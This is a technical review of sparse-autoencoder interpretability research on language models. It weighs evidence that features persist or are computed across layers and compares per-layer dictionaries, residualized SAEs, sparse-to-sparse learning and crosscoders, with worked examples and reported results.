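Some latents form long chains across layers. For example, a latent for words about panic has a close counterpart in the next layer at every step from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. This is good evidence that the feature recurs, but it doesn't show whether the feature stays the same, grows stronger or changes direction, because correlation ignores both strength and direction.

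But more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the figure rises to 80 percent in the later layers. Training noise alone could produce this much turnover, since two SAEs trained on the same data often share fewer than half of their latents. The turnover therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 replaces half of its features at every layer.

Balcells and colleagues checked whether the lost features remained in the next SAE's reconstruction error. They projected this error onto the old latent's direction and found no sign of them. They suggest that these features split or merge with others. The test could also have missed a feature that had changed direction, if the next SAE had no latent for it.

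Other latents seem to be combinations of earlier ones:

- A layer-2 latent for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer-1 latents are active as well, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This resembles an AND.
- A layer-1 latent for the word "Life" is active almost whenever either of two narrower latents is. One responds to organizations with "Life" in their names, and the other to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". This resembles an OR.
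- A layer-2 latent responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent at layer 4 responds only to evidence in court.

These cases suggest multi-step circuits, but the criterion for an AND is weak. It requires both earlier latents to be active whenever the later one is, but doesn't check that the later one is active whenever both earlier ones are. Any narrow latent that is active only when two broader ones are would pass, whether or not the model computes it from them.

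Correlation also doesn't show that one latent causes another. When Balcells and colleagues set earlier latents to zero, the effect on later ones was larger for more strongly correlated pairs, but the relationship was weak. The test would also miss a cause if a backup kept the later latent active.

### Matching latents by direction

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) match latents without running the model. They take the SAEs for two layers of Gemma 2 2B and pair all their latents one to one, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total squared distance between the weights of paired latents.

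The matching method first multiplies each decoder column by its latent's activation threshold, the smallest input at which the latent becomes active. These thresholds grow with the magnitude of the residual stream, so the multiplication restores a difference in scale between layers that the decoder columns alone don't show. This step also improved the matches.

A language model then compared the descriptions of the paired latents. For latents starting in layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually with distance but remained significant for about five layers. This supports the view that features persist across nearby layers. The method would miss a feature whose direction had changed a lot, so it provides little evidence about drift.

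In the first layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning, partly because the L0 of the SAEs there was very uneven (141 at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3, for example). When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar L0, the match between layers improved. The limit of five layers may also partly reflect the matching method. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reports considerably more similar pairs than earlier methods on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, including between the first and last layers.

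Balagansky and colleagues also used their matches to skip a layer. They encoded the stream before the layer, relabeled the latents using these matches, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onward, this did little harm to the model's predictions.

A simpler control, which skipped the layer and passed on the old SAE's reconstruction without matching any latents, did about as well as the matching in these layers. So the experiment mainly shows that a single later layer changes the residual stream only slightly. This supports persistence, but it doesn't show that the paired latents are the same feature.

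### Where a feature comes from

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trace each latent in the residual stream after a layer of Gemma 2 2B back to the stream before the layer, the attention output or the MLP output. They find the latent with the most similar decoder direction in each of these three places, then check which of the three are active on the same token.

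If only the match in the earlier stream is active, the feature probably persisted. If only the match in the MLP output is active, the MLP probably created it. If both are active, the MLP is adding to something already present. It may be amplifying the feature or contributing the later part of a feature in cross-layer superposition.

On four kinds of text, including general web pages and Python code, the origins of latents in layers 0 to 5 were often unclear, and many latents had no active match. From about layer 16, a growing share came only from the earlier residual stream, and after layer 18, fewer came only from the MLP. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features and pass on more existing ones.

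Laptev and colleagues tested these links by removing a matched latent's contribution and checking whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so similarity between directions is some evidence of a causal link. Removing one match had less effect when another was also active. We would expect this if the residual stream and the MLP both contribute to the same feature, but it doesn't distinguish amplification from cross-layer superposition.

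Comparing decoder directions also misses many causal links between latents. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for triples of latents in Pythia-160M, with one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of MLP 8, and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The third latent had to be more active when the first two occurred together than their separate effects would predict. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the third latent, counting a change of at least two standard deviations as a strong effect.

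Of 262,735 triples of latents, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88 percent of these strong triples, the final latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both of the others, so matching by direction with a cutoff of 0.7 would have missed them. A cutoff of 0.4 would still have missed 62 percent of the strong triples.

| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 (the highest-ranked) |
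| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both similarities below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both similarities below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The result is much weaker for Gemma. There, the direction of the MLP latent alone often identifies the latent it affects.

These triples look like multi-step computation, in which the MLP's contribution combines with what is already in the stream to produce something new. They don't show that most features arise this way, because the method detects changes that the MLP makes and would not count a feature that persists through layer 8. One latent can also appear in many triples, so 88 percent of triples may not correspond to 88 percent of features.

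In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed latents from the stream and measured how the paired MLP latents changed. In 92 percent of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, the MLP latent changed strongly. This isn't evidence against parallel branches, because the stream is the MLP's only input, so the MLP would depend on it in any case. Removing a latent also takes out everything along its direction, whichever layer wrote it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the link from any one earlier MLP.

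### The search in the reconstruction errors

When a feature is spread across layers, the part in any one layer can be too weak for an SAE to learn a latent for it, so cross-layer superposition could contribute to the SAE's reconstruction error. One team proposed this as an explanation for some puzzling SAE errors on Gemma 2 2B.

The team studied prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model must continue with a verb that agrees with "girls". In an existing map of the latents and errors that matter for this task, the errors at the last token were important across many consecutive layers. They influenced one another more than they influenced latents, until a latent for plural subjects appeared at layer 18. The team suspected that earlier layers were building this feature in cross-layer superposition.

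To test the idea, they replaced the errors at the last token with their averages, at every layer except the last two. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a baseline with every latent and error replaced by its average. The score fell to 0.13. They then set chosen latents back to their original values. If the errors served only to build the plural-subject latent, restoring that latent alone should have brought the score back to 1.

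Restoring one latent wasn't enough, but restoring about 25 at layers 18 and 19 brought the score to roughly 0.8. Much of the errors' effect therefore passes through a modest number of latents at these layers, but some of it takes other paths.

This is compatible with cross-layer superposition, but the errors might equally contain ordinary intermediate features that the SAEs failed to learn, which would make this a multi-step circuit with missing labels. The team found this alternative odd, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss features for something as common as verb agreement. But they could all miss a feature that is weak at every one of these layers, whether later layers add to it in parallel or amplify it. Another possibility is that replacing the errors simply pushes the activations into an unusual state that later layers handle badly, although swapping the errors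 between prompts also changed the model's answer.

The team planned to use crosscoders to test directly whether one latent accounts for what the errors contain at several layers. But too many of the crosscoders' latents never became active, and the reconstructions were not good enough to use, so the investigation stopped before that test. Even a good crosscoder would not have ruled out amplification as an alternative explanation.

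Several methods, across several models, provide good evidence that features persist over at least a few layers. Showing that layers compute one feature in parallel is much harder, and none of these studies cut the link between one MLP and the next to see whether the later one still contributes.

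## The argument against per-layer dictionaries and the repairs that keep them

A feature that persists in the residual stream for ten layers is in the training data of ten separate SAEs, and each of them has to learn it from scratch. The case against per-layer dictionaries starts here. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Many of a model's features span several layers.
2. Separate dictionaries must represent such a feature once per layer, or in parts.
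3. The copies and parts waste capacity and make circuits harder to read.
4. So the latents of per-layer dictionaries are not the model's own units.

### Which patterns the argument needs

The claim that many features persist across layers is well supported, by regression and shared dictionaries as well as by the matching studies. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung et al., 2026) fitted linear maps from the stream at one layer to the stream several layers later, and these maps explained a large part of the later layer's variance in both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. Lindsey and colleagues trained one shared dictionary on all layers of an 18-layer model, and it reached a clearly lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. Amplification, direction drift and cross-layer superposition could also produce these two results, so the results support the premise that features span layers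 but don't show which pattern is common.

The second premise holds for SAEs on the residual stream whenever a feature persists across layers. It holds for per-layer transcoders only when several MLPs write the same feature, as in amplification and cross-layer superposition. Multi-step circuits don't support the argument, because their steps involve different features, such as Copenhagen and Denmark, which should have different latents.

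Some duplication occurs within a single SAE and has nothing to do with layers. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) looked for pairs of latents in the same SAE whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26 percent of the ten most dominant latents belonged to such a pair. The encoder directions of these pairs were almost unrelated, so the two latents probably respond to different inputs and write nearly the same thing. A dictionary shared across layers could also have this problem.

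Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is too strong for features that merely persist from one layer to the next. A latent for French at layer 12 correctly describes what layer 12 contains, and its copy at layer 13 correctly describes what layer 13 contains. The only mistake would be to count them as two features. The conclusion fits cross-layer superposition much better, because there the latents of a per-layer transcoder are parts of larger features.

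### Thirteen latents for three features

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the problem of duplicate features with a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream at layer $L$. The MLPs at layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them, perhaps with an AND operation, and write feature 3 to the stream. All three features remain in the stream at layer $L+4$.

Separate SAEs on these five layers need five latents for feature 1, five for feature 2 and three for feature 3. The causal graph of these latents has 14 arrows. Ten only connect a feature to its own copy one layer later, and the other four show features 1 and 2 producing feature 3 at two successive layers. With an ideal shared dictionary, the graph has three latents and two arrows.

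| Dictionary | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the residual stream | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ideal shared dictionary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The row for transcoders is based on the assumption that features 1 and 2 each come from a single MLP. If so, most of the reduction in latents comes from modeling what the MLPs write instead of what the stream contains, and sharing latents across layers removes only one more.

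How much the copies waste is also debatable. A shared latent needs weights for every layer, so a shared dictionary for $L$ layers takes $L$ times as much compute to train as separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. Lindsey and colleagues found that, at large budgets, separate SAEs needed about half as much training compute as a shared dictionary to reach the same loss. However, the shared dictionary needed far fewer active latents in total to describe the whole model at a given error.

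Results for transcoders are mixed too. In a joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, researchers from five organizations compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2. The cross-layer ones generally did better, but the per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLPs in a vision transformer.

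### How a missing latent breaks a chain

The stronger complaint is about circuits. To explain an output, a researcher works backwards from it, finding which earlier latents activated each latent. Anything the latents don't account for goes into an error term, which the researcher can't trace any further back.

Suppose the SAE at layer $L+2$ has no latent for feature 1. The latent for feature 1 at layer $L+3$ is active, but its input comes from the error at $L+2$, so the trace stops there even though the feature was in the stream throughout. If each of the five SAEs independently has a 90 percent chance of including feature 1, all five include it only 59 percent of the time. A single latent shared across the layers would have to be learned only once, but if it were missing, the feature would be missing at every layer.

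A missing latent does less damage in a graph of per-layer transcoders, because an early latent can also act directly on a much later one through the residual stream. Only the part of the signal that went through the missing latent's MLP is lost. But in a long chain of amplifying latents, like the Copenhagen chain, this loss can happen at many points.

Two scores from Ameisen and colleagues suggest how much path length matters. Completeness is the share of the inputs to a graph's important nodes that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. On one representative prompt, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had almost equal completeness, at 0.78 and 0.80, but their replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61.

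If each step preserves 78 percent of the influence, about 37 percent is left after four steps. At 80 percent per step, 61 percent is left after 2.2 steps. These step counts are close to the average path lengths of 3.7 and 2.3 that Ameisen and colleagues measured on a different prompt. This rough calculation suggests that per-layer transcoders lose more of the influence mainly because their paths are longer, rather than because their latents account for much less of it at each step.

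### Five tests of a cleaner unit

If per-layer latents aren't the model's own units, another dictionary's latents may not be either. Researchers often describe a new method's latents as cleaner, which can mean at least five different things:

- Fewer units: the dictionary describes the whole model with fewer latents, or fewer active ones, at the same error.
- Better reconstruction: the error is lower, or the model predicts text better when the reconstruction replaces its activations.
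- Interpretability: a short description of a latent predicts when it will be active on new text.
- Causal faithfulness: changing a latent has the effects in the model that the dictionary predicts, through the same intermediate steps.
- Stability: another training run with a different random seed finds the same latent.

A dictionary can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Even 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction close to the best. But for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of the latents learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched a latent learned from 500 million, compared with 29 percent of those learned from 50 million. Interpretability scores didn't consistently rise with stability either, and in several settings they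 were higher for SAEs trained on less data.

A high reconstruction score can be misleading. Transformers often have massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that become enormous on a few tokens, and these can make a single direction account for nearly all of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

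Matching the model's output doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of one layer's activations. These SAEs explained more of the model's performance per latent, but inserting one moved the activations at later layers much further from the originals. The model may have been computing similar outputs in a different way. Adding the later layers' activations to the training goal removed most of this difference.

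The five-organization report describes a related conflict. Fine-tuning a variant of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2's outputs brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, reducing the KL divergence between them from 0.33 to 0.20. But the trace became slightly worse, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

Cross-layer transcoders reduce the number of latents, but they can represent a multi-step circuit as a sum of single steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model. *fmxcoders* finds that one or two layers effectively determine the activation of each latent in standard crosscoders, even though the latents are shared across layers.

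Stability is the easiest of the five to misread. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of latents were stable when each SAE kept 64 latents active per token, 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256. The language model was the same each time, so stability partly reflects the training settings.

Unstable latents aren't necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that these latents have little effect individually but fall into small subspaces that recur from run to run. If a feature occupies a plane instead of a line, two runs can recover the same plane but different axes within it.

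### Replies that leave training alone

Defenders of per-layer dictionaries can reply that it is reasonable to ask what a single layer contains. Someone who wants to detect a concept at layer 12, or change the model's behavior by intervening there, loses nothing if layer 13 has another latent for the same feature. A separate SAE also takes less compute to train for this purpose, as discussed above. But this reply doesn't apply to tracing a computation through the whole model.

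Another reply is to train the dictionaries separately and group the duplicates afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues agree that this could work in principle, for example by clustering latents that are active on the same tokens. They expect it to be difficult in practice because SAE training is partly random.

Delisle and Tan found that only 44 to 68 percent of latents recur between two SAEs trained identically except for the seed, and matching latents between two different layers is unlikely to be easier. If 60 percent of latents had a counterpart at the next layer, and failures were independent, only 13 percent would form an unbroken chain through five layers. The real figure is probably higher, because some latents are stable in almost every run.

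Better matching methods can recover some of the loss. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* does this by comparing latents in a common reference space. But a language model judged the similarity of the matched latents, on 100 pairs per comparison, so the result concerns what the latents mean, not whether one causes the other. Matching also becomes harder when many latents are active, and Balagansky and colleagues had trouble pairing all latents accurately once more than about 100 were active per token. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that crosscoders avoid the matching problem by tying the dictionaries together from the start. Grouping latents also can't supply one that a dictionary never learned, whatever method is used.

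### Residualized SAEs

The third reply is to repair how the SAEs are trained. Poduval and colleagues keep a separate SAE for each layer but train each one to reconstruct only what is new at that layer. They call these residualized SAEs, or ReSAEs.

They first choose a few layers, such as 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. Let $h_m$ be the residual stream at the $m$-th chosen layer. A regression on 500,000 tokens gives the matrix $A_m$ and vector $c_m$ that best predict the next chosen layer from this one. The prediction error is

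$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m).$$

The SAE for layer $m+1$ then learns to reconstruct $r_{m+1}$ instead of $h_{m+1}$. The first chosen layer has no predecessor, so its SAE reconstructs the stream minus the average. The equations here omit the step that rescales each $r$ to a standard size.

To get back to the original stream, the method adds the predictable part again:

$$\hat h_{m+1} = A_m \hat h_m + c_m + \hat r_{m+1}.$$

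The prediction now starts from the reconstruction $\hat h_m$, so errors at an early layer carry over to later ones.

The same idea applies when the reconstructions replace the model's activations at several layers in one run. The stream $\tilde h_{m+1}$ at layer $m+1$ then already reflects the earlier replacements. A ReSAE encodes $\tilde h_{m+1} - (A_m \hat h_m + c_m)$, which removes the part of the stream predicted from the reconstruction $\hat h_m$ at layer $m$.

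Suppose a feature has strength 10 and persists across layers, and every SAE reconstructs features at 90 percent of their strength. With ordinary SAEs at four layers, the feature shrinks from 10 to 9, then 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6. With ReSAEs, it drops to 9 at the first layer. The predicted strength at the next layer is also 9, which matches the actual strength, so there is nothing left to encode and the feature stays at 9.

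In the example with 13 latents, ReSAEs on all five layers could ideally use just three latents. A feature that merely persists from layer to layer adds nothing to the prediction errors, but an AND does, because no linear map can compute it exactly.

Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs of the same size (65,536 latents per layer). On Pythia-1.4B, they varied $k$, the average number of active latents per token at each layer, from 40 to 320. On Gemma 2 9B, they fixed $k$ at 160 and varied the distance between the chosen layers.

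| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: explained variance, over all $k$ | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Pythia: similarity of the closest decoder directions, $k=80$ (lower is less redundant) | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Pythia: probing accuracy with five latents, $k=40$ | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Gemma: probing accuracy with one latent | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Gemma: rise in cross entropy, replacing all chosen layers in one run | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |

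ReSAEs explain less variance but do less harm to the model's predictions. On Gemma, they cut the rise in cross entropy by about half at every spacing. Even so, a rise of 0.743 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token falls to less than half its former value.

On Pythia, the advantage depends on $k$. When each SAE received clean activations from the intact model, ReSAEs did better at every $k$, reaching a cross entropy of 2.398 at $k=320$, against 2.260 for the intact model. When the replacements fed into one another, ordinary SAEs did better at the smallest values of $k$, and ReSAEs did better only at 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues suggest that with too few active latents, the SAEs leave out information that the chain of predictions can't restore.

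Comparisons at equal $k$ also need care because a ReSAE's reconstruction can draw on more active latents than an ordinary SAE's. An ordinary SAE rewrites the whole stream at its layer, so everything that later layers receive has to pass through $k$ active latents. A ReSAE adds its $k$ latents to a prediction that already contains the contributions of latents at all earlier chosen layers. With seven chosen layers in Gemma and $k=160$, the last reconstruction can draw on up to 1,120 active latents, against 160 for the ordinary SAE. Both methods use the same total number of active latents across the model, but part of the ReSAE's gain may come from having more of them available at later layers.

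ReSAEs also did worse on one of the tests, spurious correlation removal, in which a researcher deletes latents to make a classifier ignore an irrelevant attribute without losing the relevant one. Ordinary SAEs usually scored higher on Pythia. Deleting latents at all four layers with $k=160$, for example, gave −0.013 for ordinary SAEs and −0.124 for ReSAEs, where negative scores mean the deletion made things worse.

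### Sparse-to-sparse learning

ReSAEs are meant to remove the copies. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead keep them and try to make them easier to follow from layer to layer.

Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, which work like a transcoder for the entire layer, attention included. If $h_t$ is the stream entering layer $t$, then

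$$z_t = \mathrm{TopK}(W^t_{\text{enc}}h_t + b^t_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h_{t+1} = W^t_{\text{dec}}z_t + b^t_{\text{dec}},$$

where TopK keeps the largest $K$ entries and sets the rest to zero. Training has two phases. In the first, $K$ is 64 and every layer learns to predict the stream at the next one, except the last layer, which learns to reproduce the model's output.

In the second phase, $K$ drops to 32 and training proceeds backwards from the last layer. When it reaches layer $t$, the encoder of layer $t+1$ is already fixed. Let $E_{t+1}$ stand for that encoder, including its TopK step. Layer $t$ now minimizes

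$$\mathcal{L}_t = \|E_{t+1}(\hat h_{t+1}) - E_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\|_2^2 .$$

Each layer's dictionary no longer has to predict the whole residual stream at the next layer, only which latents will be active there and how strongly. Because training starts from the output, this should favor latents that matter for the model's final prediction. It may also drop features that contribute little to the next layer's 32 active latents.

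Kaneko and colleagues tested the method on eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They measured what share of each latent's connections to the next layer goes to its five strongest targets. On GPT-2 small, the share was 50 percent with the method, 21 percent with ordinary SAEs and 35 percent with crosscoders. In GPT-2 Large, they could follow a latent for praise such as "highly recommended" from layer 14 to layer 17.

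This measure overlaps with the training goal, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge, so a high score mostly shows that training worked. As a control, they trained a direct map from one layer's latents to the next layer's, without passing through the residual stream. Its connections were more concentrated, at 77 percent on average against 54 percent for the full method, but it distorted the model's output almost four times as much.

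Another control used each layer's stream as the prediction for the next layer. With no training, one layer's encoder outputs (before TopK) explained 32 percent of the variance in the next layer's, compared with 59 percent for the full method. More than half of the apparent correspondence could therefore come from the stream changing slowly from layer to layer.

The more independent evidence comes from intervening on the latents. With the overall change to the output held equal, steering with these latents had the largest effect on sentiment or truthfulness in 15 of 16 comparisons. In seven of the eight models, removing the most active latents also changed the output more than removing those of end-to-end SAEs, the strongest rival. This is some evidence that the latents are causally relevant, although it doesn't show that the chain of latents follows the model's own steps.

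Kaneko and colleagues also tried giving all layers the same encoder, which did worst both in correspondence and in preserving the output. If features drift, a single encoder direction can't detect the same feature equally well at every layer, so sharing latents this rigidly may do more harm than keeping separate dictionaries.

### The model's structure or the training method

ReSAEs work by removing content that carries over from one layer to the next, so their success depends on the model's features spanning layers. If they keep separate dictionaries from producing many duplicates, that would therefore not be evidence that the features were confined to single layers and bad training was to blame. It would show that researchers can handle features that span layers without sharing latents.

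A ReSAE wouldn't show whether a feature was amplified, computed in parallel or drifting between layers. In the two-MLP examples, a linear map can turn $0.6\,\phi$ into $1.0\,\phi$ whether MLP 2 amplified the feature or computed its share in parallel. A linear map can also rotate a drifting feature. In each case the prediction error is zero, so the ReSAE for the later layer has no latent for the feature.

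The linear map can also remove a step that the model computes. If a token names only one city, "this is in Denmark" is the sum of "this is Copenhagen", "this is Aarhus" and so on. A linear map can compute that sum from the earlier layer, so the later ReSAE would lack the Denmark feature even though the model had to compute it. Poduval and colleagues raise a similar worry about nonlinear predictors, which could remove still more.

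Delisle and Tan's work is a good example of how to separate the two kinds of fault. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five models, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, although roughly half of all latents had one. The cause was the dominant direction from massive activations. An SAE can build this direction from many different combinations of latents, and each run found a different combination.

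Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from between 4 and 39.5 percent to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, however, the share stayed between 44 and 68 percent. The method therefore caused the instability of the most important latents, but the rest of the instability has some other source.

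The same direction may account for part of ReSAEs' success. It makes up 96 percent of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B and 70 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Early layers write it and later ones mostly carry it along, so a linear map can probably predict it from one middle layer to the next without using any latents. Training ordinary SAEs with this direction removed reduced their harm to the model's predictions by up to 44 percent. Comparing ReSAEs with those SAEs would show how much of the ReSAEs' advantage comes from thousands of duplicated features and how much from one very large direction.

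Some of the remaining instability comes from the method. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder, which computes all latents in a single pass, with a separate optimization for each input. Agreement between dictionaries from different runs improved by 17.6 percent over the average of six SAE designs. Cross-layer structure can't explain the improvement, since every run uses the same activations.

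Ghosh and colleagues prove that two training runs will converge on the same latents if they share an objective, use representative samples and reach the optimum, and if all optimal solutions contain the same latents. If the last condition fails, more data and better optimization won't help.

Cross-layer superposition could remain even if all four conditions held. Two runs on the output of MLP 1 might find exactly the same latent for the $0.6\,\phi$ that MLP 1 writes, and this latent would be stable, interpretable and accurate about that MLP. To learn that the latent is only part of a feature, researchers would still have to look at MLP 2, and cut the link between the two MLPs to see whether MLP 2 contributes its share independently.

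## Crosscoders: one dictionary for many layers

If two MLPs each contribute part of a feature, a dictionary that covers both could learn the parts as one latent. Lindsey and colleagues introduced such a dictionary in October 2024 and called it a crosscoder. Researchers can train it on the residual stream at several layers or on the outputs of several MLPs. All the layers share one set of latents, but each latent can have a different direction and strength at each layer.

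### One set of activations, one decoder per layer

For a token whose activations at the chosen layers are $h_1, \dots, h_L$, the crosscoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}z + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}.$$

A crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix for each layer. It sums the encoders' outputs and then applies a ReLU, which gives a single vector of latent activations $z$ shared by all layers. Each layer's decoder matrix then reconstructs that layer's activations from $z$. With only one layer, the equations are those of an ordinary SAE.

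Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the crosscoder covers two layers with two latents. Feature 1 is present at both layers but drifts, from the direction $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 to $(0.8, 0.6)$ at layer 2. Feature 2 first appears at layer 2, along $(0, 1)$. On a token where feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, the activations are

$$h_1 = (2,\,0), \qquad h_2 = 2\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 1\,(0,\,1) = (1.6,\,2.2).$$

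These encoder matrices recover the two strengths, with all biases at zero:

$$W^1_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Latent 1 receives $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ from layer 1 and $0.625 \times 1.6 = 1$ from layer 2, so its activation is 2. Latent 2 receives 2.2 from layer 2, but 1.2 of this comes from feature 1. Latent 2's weight on layer 1 subtracts this 1.2 ($-0.6 \times 2 = -1.2$), which leaves an activation of 1.

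Latent 1 has decoder columns $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 and $(0.8, 0.6)$ at layer 2. Latent 2 has $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Scaling each latent's columns by its activation (2 for latent 1, 1 for latent 2) and summing at each layer gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ exactly. Two separate SAEs would need three latents, one at layer 1 and two at layer 2, and all three would be active on this token.

### Why the penalty adds up the norms of each layer

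The training loss combines the reconstruction errors of all layers with a sparsity penalty. If $d^\ell_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell}\|d^\ell_i\|_2 .$$

The penalty multiplies each latent's activation $z_i$ by the sum of its decoder norms across layers. Shrinking $z_i and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, so the columns don't need a fixed length. Their norms can show how strongly the latent is present at each layer.

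The summed penalty is no smaller when layers share a latent than when each layer has its own. In the example above, with $\lambda = 1$, it is $2 \times (1+1) + 1 \times (0+1) = 5$, the same as for separate SAEs. It might seem more natural to treat a latent's decoder columns as one long vector and use its norm, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d^\ell_i\|^2}$, which would reduce the penalty to $2\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 3.8$.

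Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it makes a crosscoder's loss directly comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs. Under the joint norm, the sparsity penalty for a latent equally strong at 18 layers would be only $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ times that for a single-layer latent, so the crosscoder could have a lower loss without being a better dictionary.

They also wanted to find latents specific to particular layers, which the sum favors. If a latent has norm 1 at one layer, giving it a norm of 0.1 at another raises the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only 0.005, so training with the sum will often set such small norms to zero. The joint norm balances reconstruction error against the total number of active latents better, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest it for cases where neither comparability nor layer-specific latents matter.

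The choice also affects cross-layer superposition. Suppose a crosscoder covers the outputs of two MLPs that write $0.6\,\phi$ and $0.4\,\phi$, and nothing else is present. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be what the latent contributes at each layer. With the summed penalty, it costs

$$(0.6 - s_1)^2 + \lambda s_1 + (0.4 - s_2)^2 + \lambda s_2 .$$

Training can choose each decoder norm independently, so this is the same problem that two separate SAEs face. With $\lambda = 1$, the best contributions are again 0.1 and 0, and the crosscoder misses MLP 2's share. With the joint norm, they are about 0.18 and 0.12, so the latent includes both shares. Reading from both layers may still help the encoder detect a faint feature, but summing the norms does not reduce the penalty for representing weak parts.

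The joint norm has its own drawback, which is that it gives an extra incentive to merge the steps of a multi-step circuit into one latent. If a Copenhagen feature at layer 1 and a Denmark feature at layer 2 are both active at strength 1, the penalty is 2 for two separate latents and 1.4 for a merged one. But the merged latent would be wrong on texts that mention only Aarhus, which involve Denmark but not Copenhagen.

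Some evidence on these penalties comes from model diffing, in which researchers train a crosscoder on two models, often the same model before and after fine-tuning, instead of two layers. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the summed penalty produces latents exclusive to one model and the joint norm does not. But the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things.

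They reproduced this problem in artificial data with 700 true features and a crosscoder of 1,024 latents. It disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 features. They argue that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to cover more to be worth including. By the same reasoning, a crosscoder for 18 layers should favor features that persist through all of them, and its single-layer latents could become broad and hard to interpret.

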